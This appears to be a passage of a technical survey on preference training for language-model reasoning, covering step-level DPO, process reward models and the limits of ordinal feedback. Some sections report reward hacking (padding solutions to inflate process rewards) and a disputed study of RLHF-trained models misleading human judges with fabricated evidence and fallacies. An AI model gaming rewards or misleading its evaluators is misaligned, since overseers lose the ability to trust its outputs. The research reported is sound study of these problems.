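Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about meaning (a), the organisation of the written trace. After SFT, the model's responses on MATH-500 went from almost no phrases of reflection or reconsideration to about 42 each, and became nearly six times as long. The closest equivalent for DPO is the experiment with headings, which shows that a preference between whole responses can greatly increase a feature of layout. Headings differ from plans and checks, but DPO treats them all the same way, so it could also make checks far too common.

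The evidence on meaning (b), whether each step is valid and uses earlier results, is less direct. Lee and colleagues define step coherence in almost the same way, but they graded the traces the model trained on, not the ones it wrote afterwards. Pang and colleagues measured only final answers. Their model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, and its steps probably improved too, since most of those problems need several correct steps in a row. But a solution can still reach the right answer through two false products, as in the school pencil problem.

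## Preferences over smaller units: tokens, steps and plans

The DPO loss can compare two versions of one step, or two plans, as well as complete solutions, as long as both texts continue the same text. Since 2024, researchers have built such pairs so that the label applies to the specific part of a solution that is better or worse. If this works, the second premise describes how people usually collect preferences, and we can infer little from it about what DPO can learn. Labeling then becomes the difficulty, because someone has to decide where a step begins and ends, and a person or a model has to judge it.

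### What counts as a step

Written reasoning has no agreed unit. A solution to the school pencil problem might read "7 boxes of 12 make 84, and 16 pupils need 80, so 4 are left." This is one step if the text is split at full stops, and three if it is split at each calculation. If the model writes 82 instead of 84, splitting at full stops gives one wrong step that also contains the correct product 80.

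The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways to divide a reasoning trace into units. Some methods give a value to every token, some merge neighbouring steps, some divide the trace according to the model's confidence, and others use a large language model to divide it. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) use a language model to divide the traces they train on, but line breaks to divide the traces they use to check their estimates. "Step-level" results in two papers may therefore be based on quite different units.

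The labels also differ in meaning. A correctness label records whether a step is true and follows from what came before, while a value label records how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point. In "7 × 12 = 82. Wait, that's 84", the first step is incorrect but has a high value, because the error barely reduces the model's chance of reaching the right answer. A valid step can have a low value if it commits the model to an approach that it can't finish. Only correctness labels directly concern validity, which is meaning (b) of structured reasoning.

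### Training on the first wrong step

Lai and colleagues introduced Step-DPO in 2024. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, describe its central idea, which is to train only on the first mistake in a solution. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A judge, usually GPT-4 or a person, reads a wrong solution and finds the first step that contains an error.
2. The correct steps before the error become a prefix that both halves of the new pair share.
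3. Sampling from that prefix supplies a correct version of the next step.
4. The correct step and the wrong step form a preference pair.

The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, with single steps in place of whole solutions and the shared prefix added to the prompt.

For 17 × 6, the preference pair ranks "7 × 6 = 42" above "7 × 6 = 48", with both following "10 × 6 = 60". The loss covers only this step, so training no longer penalizes "total 108", which correctly adds 60 and 48 but which ordinary DPO penalizes along with the error. One pair can now isolate a mistake that would otherwise require many pairs branching at different points.

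Step-DPO never trains the model on what comes after an error, so the model gets no practice at noticing a mistake and going back, which is much of what long reasoning traces consist of. The two versions of a step also tend to be nearly identical, which makes the pair prone to likelihood displacement. *CPL* (2024), which trains on steps of a plan, argues that looking for the first error may give accurate preferences but explores few of the many paths a solution could take.

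Xu and colleagues add that Step-DPO is closer to a way of building data than to a new training method, since the loss is unchanged. They are right, and this makes Step-DPO easy to adapt. For example, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used it as a baseline but replaced GPT-4 with a process reward model, a network trained to score individual steps, to find the errors. The reward model's training labels came from sampled completions, so the "first wrong step" became something like the first step from which the language model tends to fail.

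### Step labels from final answers

A program that can check only final answers can still produce labels for steps. Starting from the end of a step, the model finishes the solution $N$ times, and the share of correct answers is the estimated value of the step:

$$v(s_i) = \frac{\text{number of continuations from } s_i \text{ that reach the correct answer}}{N}$$

This needs no expert, but it takes a lot of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, ten steps per solution and eight continuations per step, the model has to write 2,560 continuations for each problem. The estimates are also rough. If the true chance of success is one half, eight continuations give a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

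Monte Carlo tree search is more selective. It builds a tree of partial solutions, extends the branches that look promising, and updates each node's value from the results further down. Two branches from the same node share a prefix, so a high-value branch and a low-value one make a preference pair. MCTS-DPO, a 2024 method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, collects its pairs this way, although its values come from the model's evaluations of its own steps. OmegaPRM, also from 2024, uses binary search to find the first error faster. It tests the middle of a solution, and if continuations from there still reach the right answer, the error must come later. Repeating this takes about four tests for a ten-step solution.

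Xu and colleagues take a bigger shortcut by giving every step the label of its whole solution. They sample 32 solutions to each problem, label all the steps in a solution as good if the final answer is right and bad if it is wrong, and train a process reward model on these labels. The model can still learn to distinguish steps because it is trained on many solutions. If "10 × 6 = 60" appears in 80 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, the best prediction for it is 0.8, while "7 × 6 = 48" appears almost only in wrong ones and gets a score near 0. PPO's value function learns about steps from whole solutions in much the same way.

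Full-Step-DPO, their training method, uses the scores to weight every step of both solutions. If step $i$ has score $r_i$, its weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}\ \text{ in the preferred solution,}\qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}\ \text{ in the rejected one.}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how uneven the weights are. At $\gamma = 0$, all steps in a solution have equal weight, and the method is ordinary DPO except that it divides each solution's contribution to the gradient by its number of steps. Xu and colleagues report that Full-Step-DPO beat both DPO and Step-DPO on four base models.

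The weights don't always fall where one would want them, though. Suppose the scorer is perfect, the model gets 7 × 6 right 80% of the time, and $\gamma$ is 1:

| Step | Score, preferred solution | Weight | Score, rejected solution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 7 × 6 = 42, or 48 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.41 |
| total 102, or 108 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.41 |

The shared first step no longer cancels, so training makes it slightly more likely, which is an improvement on DPO. But "total 108" is penalized as much as "7 × 6 = 48", because a solution that has already gone wrong has a low value at every later step. Weights based on the change in value from one step to the next would penalize only "48", because the value drops from 0.8 to 0 at that step and stays at 0 afterwards.

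*CPL* uses such changes, or advantages, to tell the loss how much better one plan step is than another. *GPO* (2025) proves what preferences between steps can achieve when advantages determine them. If $A(y_i)$ is the amount by which step $y_i$ raises or lowers the reference model's chance of success, then DPO on pairs of single steps has the same best policy as the objective

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})\; e^{A(y_i)/\beta}\Big]$$

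Training then copies the reference model's steps, with more weight on those that helped. In the multiplication problem, writing 42 has an advantage of +0.2 and writing 48 has one of −0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes 42 with probability 0.916. The optimal policy for whole solutions gives the same probability here because the model has no choices left to make after writing the product.

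The equivalence assumes that the worse step is sometimes preferred, with a frequency that depends on the difference in advantage, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the better step is always preferred, the loss keeps falling as the other step's probability approaches zero, and the size of the advantage no longer matters. In the experiments, training on critical steps improved on ordinary DPO in all seven reported comparisons, by 1 to 7 points. The largest gains were from 20.0% to 26.7%, which would be two more problems solved on a test of thirty.

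The units can be as small as single tokens. Liu and colleagues' survey describes OREAL, which estimates each token's importance using only final answers as feedback. It also describes ImplicitPRM, which trains a scorer on labels for whole responses. The score has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, so it can be split into scores for individual steps without any step or token labels.

All these methods can assign credit more precisely than ordinary DPO, but when the labels come only from final answers, they still reward reaching a correct answer rather than reasoning validly.

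### Step labels against outcome labels

Xiong and colleagues compared DPO, Step-DPO and GRPO on the same problems, starting from models that had already been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1 traces. For DPO and GRPO, a program checked the final answer of each complete solution. For Step-DPO, the researchers chose several points in a solution, sampled alternative next steps at each, and estimated each step's chance of success from eight continuations. They kept a pair of steps only if one's estimated chance was at least about 1.5 times the other's. To save computation, they used a small model to write the continuations for the easier tests and sampled with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which gives more weight to partial solutions that look likely to succeed.

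The figures are average accuracies over two mathematics tests, a test of graduate-level science and a test of logical reasoning with conflicting rules:

| Training after SFT | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-MATH-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.0 | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| Step-DPO | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 48.4 | 59.9 | 60.0 |

Applying preferences to steps instead of whole solutions raised scores by 6 to 8 points. The gain was larger on AIME 2024, where solutions are long, at 10 to 13 points for each model. Such a large difference is hard to attribute to noise, but Step-DPO may also have had more pairs to learn from, because it can extract several from one solution.

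Step-DPO and GRPO, however, finished within a point of each other, even though GRPO had no step labels. One likely reason is that GRPO's fresh samples average out much of the blame it wrongly assigns to individual steps. The comparison may understate GRPO's performance, because memory limits forced the researchers to cap its training responses at 4,096 tokens, half the limit for the other two methods. They tested all the models with up to 16,384 tokens. They also matched the training problems but not the computation, and didn't count the extra continuations needed for every step pair.

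The comparison undermines the second premise. Labelling steps clearly helps DPO, so the placement of the label matters. But a method without step labels can match the result, so labelling steps isn't the only way to teach a model to solve multi-step problems.

### Preferences over plans

The plan is the part of a trace most relevant to meaning (a), and researchers can express a preference about it separately from the calculations that carry it out. Xiong and colleagues do this by splitting the model into a planner and a step writer. The planner writes a short description of the next step, giving the type of reasoning and the subgoal. The step writer carries it out in detail, and a small third model summarizes what it wrote. The planner reads the summary before describing the following step, so it can change its approach when something fails. The planner and the step writer are the same network,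 with a small set of additional weights (a LoRA adapter) switched on for planning.

The two parts have separate preference data. Each pair for the planner contains two descriptions of the next step that follow the same history, and the preferred description is the one that more often leads the system to the right answer. Training on these pairs changes only the adapter, while training on pairs of detailed steps changes only the main network. The label therefore applies to the plan itself, though it still depends on how often the system reaches the right final answer.

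The full system averaged 54.2, 66.2 and 66.1 on the three models, 6 to 7 points above Step-DPO on an ordinary single model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also removed each ingredient in turn:

| Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| Planner and step writer | 55.3 | 66.1 |

The planner added 3.7 points with preferences over whole solutions and 7.0 with preferences over steps. Without preference training, the planner and step writer scored 42.2, so the high scores did not come from the structure alone.

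It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the plans. In a test with the smallest model, Xiong and colleagues removed the planner from the fully trained system and had the step writer produce the step descriptions as well. Accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 84.2% on MATH-500, and from 31.2% to 27.1% on AIME 2024. The planner helps, more so on harder problems, but most of the ability was in the step writer. Their analysis of the system's failures also shows that the descriptions can look orderly when the reasoning under them is not. Some traces opened several branches for the same subtask, and some repeated a guessed answer word for word under different step descriptions.

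Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HiPO*, keep a single model and divide the response instead. They took preference pairs from a mathematics question site and had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in three parts: a fuller restatement of the question, the structured reasoning, and the final answer. Each part has its own DPO loss, and so does the whole response $y$. Training minimizes their weighted sum:

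$$\mathcal{L} = w_q\mathcal{L}_{\text{question}} + w_m\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + w_a\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + w_y\mathcal{L}_{y}$$

The weights let a developer decide what the preferences should shape. The researchers trained some models on one part alone. They trained others in three stages, stressing first the restatement, then the reasoning, then both. These are averages of the accuracies they report on five mathematics benchmarks:

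| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 45.0 |
| DPO on the original answers | 49.2 | 43.9 |
| Restatement only | 54.0 | 43.0 |
| Reasoning only | 50.5 | 46.5 |
| Final answer only | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| Staged, after restatement stage | 49.4 | 46.8 |
| Staged, after reasoning stage | 53.2 | 44.1 |
| Staged, after stage with both | 53.7 | 43.7 |

Training on preferences between final answers alone did not improve the reasoning before them, and it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama. Accuracy may have fallen because a rejected answer usually follows from the rejected reasoning before it. Making that answer less likely, as with "total 108", would then train the model not to follow its own reasoning.

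The other results are harder to interpret because the two models responded differently. Training on the restatement gave Qwen its best average but made Llama worse. Llama's gain from training on the reasoning comes entirely from AIME 2024, where it rose from 7.3% to 18.3%, or about three more problems out of thirty. Its average on the other four benchmarks fell slightly. The comparison with DPO is also hard to interpret, because DPO used the original answers while HiPO used GPT-4.1's rewritten versions, and the rewriting may explain some or all of the difference. Running ordinary DPO on the rewritten answers would have separated the effect of the rewriting from the effect of HiPO's training method.

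Kachroo and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the models' solutions for coherence, accuracy and progress towards the goal, and versions of HiPO scored highest. This is some evidence that preferences over parts of a response improved how the solutions were organised. But GPT-4.1 also wrote the training texts, so its ratings may have been biased towards its own style.

### Process reward models

Reinforcement learning can also use step labels, through a process reward model that scores each step of a new solution as the policy writes it. An outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. Uesato and colleagues compared the two in 2022 on grade-school word problems, using each to choose the best of 96 solutions. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, the share of wrong final answers was nearly the same, at 14.8% with outcome scores and 14.1% with process scores, while the rate of errors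 in the steps fell from 4.4% to 3.5%. This small experiment separates valid steps from correct answers better than most later ones, and it suggests that step labels improve the validity of the steps more than the accuracy of the answers.

Lightman and colleagues found a larger effect on answers in 2023. They paid people to label the steps of solutions to MATH problems, trained a process reward model on the labels, and used it to select one of 1,860 GPT-4 solutions to each problem. The selected solution was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model. But selecting among finished solutions doesn't change the model that wrote them. The experiment shows that step scores can be used to identify good solutions, which is easier than teaching a model to write them.

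Training a model against the scores is harder because the policy can learn to exploit them. Liu and colleagues describe policies that add many correct but pointless steps, and others that write hardly any steps, without solving more problems. Padding increases the total reward when that total is a sum over steps. If each correct step scores 0.9, a five-step solution scores 4.5, and the same solution with ten trivial steps added scores 13.5.

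To remove this incentive, researchers have changed how they combine the scores. One approach rewards the difference between adjacent steps' scores, so a step that makes no progress earns nothing. PURE, a 2025 method, gives a solution the score of its worst step, so the short and the padded solution both earn 0.9. Methods such as Step-DPO compare alternative steps from the same prefix, so there is no total to inflate. However, a policy retrained on new pairs each round can still learn to produce steps that the judge wrongly rates as good.

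DeepSeek dropped process rewards when it trained DeepSeek-R1. Xiong and colleagues summarize the case against them, which they attribute partly to DeepSeek. Small steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to verify whether an intermediate step is correct. A separate reward model also adds work and gives the policy something to exploit. These objections are practical, but in DeepSeek's earlier *DeepSeekMath*, scoring each step worked better on a small model than giving each response a single score.

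Jia and colleagues proved in 2025 that outcome labels can be as statistically efficient as process labels, which casts doubt on the need for step labels. The proof requires the data to have enough coverage, meaning roughly that it includes the situations a good policy would reach. They also show that the advantage function of any policy, which can be estimated from outcomes, can serve as an optimal process reward. Xiong and colleagues' Step-DPO relies on much the same fact when it compares the chances of success after each of two steps.

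The proof concerns how much information the labels contain. It doesn't guarantee that GRPO or DPO will extract that information with the computation available, and coverage is hard to achieve on difficult problems. If none of a model's sampled solutions is correct, every outcome label is the same and the model can't learn from them, but a judge who can recognise a good first step can still provide a useful signal. Outcome labels also define success as a right answer, so however many there are, they give no reason to prefer a valid step to an invalid one that leads to the right answer equally often.

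As of 2026, the evidence on training with process rewards is still mixed. The survey covers PAPO, a study of GRPO on mathematics problems in which the model exploited process rewards when they were used alone, and training then collapsed. Multiplying process and outcome rewards gave only small, inconsistent gains over outcome rewards. Liu and colleagues conclude that process scores are often better for choosing among solutions, and that nobody yet knows whether their weakness in reinforcement learning is fundamental or due to poor implementation.

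Process reward models trained on GSM8K or MATH are also less accurate on competition problems, where extra guidance would be most useful. Those trained on mathematics transfer fairly well to physics and chemistry but poorly to psychology and history. Outside mathematics and code, no program can check the final answer, so developers can't label steps by sampling continuations and must rely on human labels or another language model's judgments.

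Several recent methods therefore check the final answer before rewarding the reasoning. PAPO's own design uses the process score only to compare correct responses, and Posterior-GRPO adds a process reward only to programs that pass their tests. A wrong answer can't earn a reward just because the judge scores its reasoning highly, but the model still learns to prefer better reasoning among correct answers. In the pencil problem, this would favour 84 − 80 = 4 over 82 − 78 = 4.

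## What a ranking of answers leaves out

A preference label records which of two texts is better, but not how much better, whether the texts are steps, plans or whole solutions. Such labels are ordinal feedback. A score, such as 0.9 out of 1, is numerical (or cardinal) feedback. The third premise of the case against preference training is that training needs information that ordinal labels leave out.

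Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a simple version of this. Two models differ on only two prompts. The first model is better on a medical question, where it avoids a dangerous error, and the second is better on a request for a poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and another about the poem. Both agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they produce identical preference data. Any algorithm that uses only this data must give both developers the same model, even though they need different ones.

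### Training as a choice among abilities

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, try to measure how much this can hurt a model's performance. They assume that pretraining gives a model a fixed set $S$ of abilities, which they call circuits, and that each ability can produce a response to any prompt. In this setup, post-training only changes which ability handles which prompt. A function $\phi$ turns the prompt $q$ into an internal representation $\phi(q)$, and a second function $g$ assigns an ability to that representation. Many prompts share a representation, so the model has to use the same ability for all of them, even if different abilities would suit them better.

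Training then resembles an election in which the abilities are the candidates and the prompts are the voters. Each prompt gives a ranking of the abilities by the quality of their responses. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives each voter's last choice 0 points, the next one up 1 point, and so on, and the candidate with the most points wins. For prompts that the model can't tell apart, standard RLHF chooses the Borda winner, a result that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) credits to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

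The reason lies in how developers fit the reward model. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of prompts on which ability $i$ beats ability $j$. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores satisfy

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} \qquad \text{for every ability } i$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $i$, and the right side is the number $i$ actually gets, both averaged over prompts. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the abilities by their wins. An ability's Borda points are its total wins over all the prompts, so ranking by Borda points gives the same order.

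### An ability that never comes first

Zhao and colleagues give an example with three prompts and three abilities, A, B and C. Their example uses symbols for some of the scores, and the numbers below satisfy its conditions. A can stand for answering directly, B for a special method that helps only with the hard prompt, and C for checking one's work.

| Ability | Easy prompt 1 | Easy prompt 2 | Hard prompt | Total utility | Borda points |
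|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |

Checking makes answers slightly worse on the easy prompts, because it lengthens them, and much better on the hard one. It has the highest total but doesn't come first on any prompt, and A wins the Borda count. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. If the reference model uses the three abilities equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the RLHF objective uses A about 99% of the time.

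A different algorithm can't reliably fix this. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. It also chooses A, which beats both B and C on two prompts out of three. Given only the rankings, A is a reasonable choice. If C scored only 0.1 on every prompt, the rankings would be the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. Choosing A when C is better loses 0.6 out of a possible 2.6, whereas choosing C when A is better loses 1.7 out of a possible 2.

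### How large the loss can get

Distortion is the utility of the best model that training could have produced, divided by the utility of the model it did produce. In the example, it is 2.6/2 = 1.3. The main theorem of Zhao and colleagues states that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some objective $u$ for which

$$\frac{\max_{M^*}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(q, M^*(q))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[u(q, M(q))\big]} \;\geq\; \Omega\big(\sqrt{|S|}\big)$$

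Here $M$ is the trained model, $M^*$ ranges over the models that training could have reached, $|S|$ is the number of abilities, and $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". The algorithm may use unlimited error-free comparisons and collect new ones as it runs. The theorem requires far more prompts than abilities or representations.

The proof uses a case where one valuable ability is hidden among many ordinary ones. Suppose a model has 100 abilities and its prompts fall into ten equally large groups that it can't distinguish. A different ability ranks first in each group, and the others follow in a fixed order. Whatever the training algorithm does, the model will use at least one of these ten top-ranked abilities on no more than a tenth of the prompts. Now suppose, without changing any rankings, that this neglected ability is worth 1 on the group where it ranks first and the others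 are worth almost nothing there, while every ability is worth about 0.01 on the other nine groups. The trained model gets an average utility of at most 0.019, while a model that always used the neglected ability would get 0.109, or 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 abilities and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51.

The theorem guarantees only that such an objective exists for each algorithm, not that any actual reasoning task has one ability worth a hundred times as much as the rest on a small share of prompts. The number of abilities is also hard to interpret. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) objects to bounds of this kind for RLHF because the space of options is extremely large and duplicating an option makes the bound worse. It assumes instead that utility is a linear function of a vector describing each option, which gives bounds that depend on the number of entries in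 the vector.

Using some numerical scores can remove most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the distortion below a constant, however many abilities there are. The rule uses a number of scores proportional to $\log^2|S|$. They describe this as logarithmic in the amount of preference data, so the number is presumably per prompt, not a total. With a million abilities, $\log^2|S|$ is about 400 (in base 2), so the number of scores may not be small.

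### If the model can tell prompts apart

The routing assumption may be false, and only studies of trained models can provide evidence about it. If post-training can create new abilities or blend old ones, the number of abilities isn't fixed and the square-root bound loses its meaning. The example also works only if the model can't recognise hard prompts. A model that could recognise them would use A on the easy prompts and B on the hard one, for a total of 3, and rankings alone would be enough to teach it this.

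Zhao and colleagues reply that reasoning models are poor at detecting when a check is needed. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google language model, review DeepSeek-R1's traces for ten questions, and it labeled the vast majority of the backtracking unnecessary. A model that checks almost everywhere behaves like ability C. But ten questions is a very small sample, and a check that finds no error isn't necessarily wasted if the model couldn't have predicted that result.

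The proof by Whitfill and Slocum requires only two reachable models that are each better on a different prompt, so it holds without the routing assumption. They also found signs of such trade-offs in practice. During an ordinary DPO run, the average loss on 100 held-out pairs fell, but 27% of the pairs ended up with a higher loss than at the start.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

People don't always choose the same response when they see the same pair twice, and their inconsistency can indicate how strong a preference is. A labeller who chooses one solution over another in 52% of comparisons presumably thinks it only slightly better. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the utilities as scores, we can recover the utility differences from how often each response wins.

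This is enough to reverse the example's result. On an easy prompt, A is only 0.1 better than C, so labellers choose A 52% of the time. On the hard prompt, C is 0.8 better than A, so they choose C 69% of the time. Each ability's expected wins per prompt add up to 1.17 for C, 1.03 for A and 0.80 for B, so C now wins the Borda count.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* proves a more general version for ordinary elections, where every voter gets the same winner. Let $\lambda$ measure how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), the distortion of the Borda count is then at most

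$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}\right)^2$$

regardless of the number of candidates. At $\lambda = 1$, the value used above, the bound is 1.17. At $\lambda = 20$ it is 100. In the three-prompt example, labellers with $\lambda = 20$ would choose A over C on easy prompts 88% of the time, and A would win again. More consistent labellers therefore provide less information about strength. A language model that labels pairs without random sampling gives the same verdict every time, and its consistency reveals nothing about strength at all.

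*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that Nash learning has nearly the smallest worst-case distortion possible for choices of this kind, including when a KL penalty keeps the policy near its reference model. So a better algorithm helps when the labels have the right kind of noise.

It is doubtful that the noise in people's choices reliably shows how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that fixes dangerous medical advice. Almost everybody would choose the better response in both cases, so the choice rates are nearly identical even though the second improvement matters far more. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison per pair, so a reward model can estimate a choice rate only by pooling pairs that it treats as similar. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for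 Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that when users differ, their combined choice rates need not identify the average utility of a response. For example, a rate of 52% could mean that everybody is nearly indifferent or that two groups disagree strongly.

Zhao and colleagues add that the developer must know the exact relationship between utility and choice. Suppose the chance of choosing a response is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. A response worth 1 then beats one worth 0.1 in 91% of comparisons, and so does a response worth 0.001 against one worth 0.0001. The developer can therefore infer the ratio of utilities within a prompt from these rates, but not which prompts matter more. For this version of the Bradley-Terry model, Zhao and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow in proportion to $|S|$ itself. This bound is larger than the one for noiseless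 rankings because the theorem allows some prompts to have much more total utility at stake than others.

### When an answer is either right or wrong

For mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, the loss from ranking can disappear completely. Give a right answer a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, and count a tie as half a win. The points that ability $i$ gets against $j$ on prompt $q$ are then

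$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(u_i(q) - u_j(q)\big)$$

which equals 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Summed over all opponents and prompts, this is a constant plus a positive multiple of $i$'s number of right answers. The Borda count therefore picks the most accurate ability. Pairs labelled by checking answers, like those of Pang and colleagues, avoid the problem in the same way, because they leave out comparisons between two right answers.

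Recording ties can also help when quality comes in degrees. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labellers to declare a tie unless one response is much better. If labellers in the three-prompt example call any difference below 0.25 a tie, C gets 4.5 points, A gets 3 and B gets 1.5. But this works only if the developer chooses a suitable threshold.

Developers who force labellers to choose lose this protection. When both solutions are right, labellers must choose based on something else, such as length or style, and their choice can then count against a useful habit.

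### Judges that prefer the direct solution

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an annotator would prefer a correct solution that backtracks or one that doesn't. They took 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, though their main text mentions only 50 in all. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten solutions to each question. The researchers discarded the wrong ones and looked for one correct solution that backtracked and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro then served as the annotator and chose the better of the two. Its prompt was either a set of standard RLHF instructions, adapted from those OpenAI gave its labellers, or a short request to say which solution was better.

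The first comparison put the shortest direct solution against the longest one with backtracking. A second used the shortest solution of each kind, to reduce the effect of length. A third used a different judge. Each cell gives the percentage of choices for backtracking, then for the direct solution:

| Comparison | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Standard | 41 / 52 | 22 / 78 |
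| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Short | 30 / 70 | 6 / 94 |
| Shortest of each kind | Standard | 44 / 56 | 28 / 72 |
| Shortest of each kind | Short | 30 / 70 | 22 / 78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as judge | Standard | 19 / 74 | 28 / 72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as judge | Short | 19 / 78 | 22 / 78 |

The judges preferred the direct solution in every row. But the number of pairs must have been small, because a question was usable only if the model had solved it both ways. Every MATH percentage is a multiple of 1/18 and every LiveBench percentage is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests 18 and 27 pairs. A judge with no preference would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time, so the MATH results probably reflect a real preference. The 41% to 52% split on LiveBench could easily be due to chance.

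Gemini 2.0 Pro's preference for direct solutions doesn't seem to come from the standard instructions, which tell the labeller to mark down overly long or rambling answers. The preference was even stronger with the short instructions, which don't mention length.

The experiment covers only cases where the direct solution was right, which are the easy prompts of the three-prompt example. A preference dataset also contains cases where checking caught an error. In the earlier invented example, a model got 80% of problems right with a check and 60% without one. If each pair contains one checked and one unchecked attempt, only the checked attempt is right in 32% of pairs, only the unchecked one in 12%, both in 48%, and neither in 8%. Suppose the labeller prefers right answers to wrong ones, breaks ties between right answers 78 to 22 against checking, as Gemini 2.0 Pro did on MATH, and splits ties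 between wrong answers evenly. Checking then wins only 47% of all pairs, so preference training would make it rarer even though checking raises accuracy by 20 points. With the LiveBench split of 56 to 44 against checking, it would win 57% of pairs and become more common.

Human annotators may have the opposite preference to simulated ones, since length bias is a known problem with RLHF. But much of the preference data that developers now use comes from language models, and for that data a language model is the right annotator to test. Developers can also ask labellers to reward backtracking, or at least not to penalise it. Zhao and colleagues accept this remedy but point out that developers would need to know in advance which habits help.

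### What people miss in long answers

The theorems of Zhao and colleagues assume that the better response wins the comparison always, or at least more often than not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge long answers under time pressure. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens and read a model's argument for one of the answers. In the other, ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

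Even before RLHF, people misjudged about 31% of the programs and 41 to 43% of the answers, for which guessing would have been wrong about half the time. Wen and colleagues then trained the models with PPO on rewards that imitated human judgement. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the question task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, with more convincing fabricated evidence and subtler fallacies. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people wrote.

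Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the finding that RLHF taught models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim, though they describe their counter-evidence as partial. The human error rates measured before RLHF don't depend on that training, and they are high enough to matter. If a labeller has three minutes and can't tell a sound argument from a fallacy, the preference label may reward the fallacy. A numerical score from the same labeller would show how strongly they prefer an answer, but it would have the same fault.

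### Asking for numbers

Whitfill and Slocum collected numerical feedback by asking how much labellers would pay to replace one response with the other. Nobody actually paid. The researchers gathered these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of chat responses, with five labellers, who reported that it took 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. If $w$ is the stated value of moving from response $y$ to $y'$, their version of DPO minimises

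$$\big(\hat r(x,y') - \hat r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, as in DPO. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart, as it did when preferring three headings to two filled a model's answers with headings. This loss has a target, and training stops pushing once the difference in implicit reward reaches $w$.

The clearest improvement came in a simulation where one version of Mistral-7B was trained on the sizes of the differences between a reward model's scores and another only on their signs. The first version earned about 50% more reward, but the same reward model graded the results, which favoured the method trained on its scores. With the human data, the two methods gave the preferred response about equally often, in 51.6% and 51.1% of held-out pairs. When the researchers weighted each pair by how strongly people said they preferred one response, the numerical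 method led by 56.7% to 52.8%, but on pairs that differed only in style it trailed by 55.6% to 66.7%. Its training had given more weight to the differences people said they cared about. The data came from chat, so these results don't show whether training on scores would preserve checking or backtracking.

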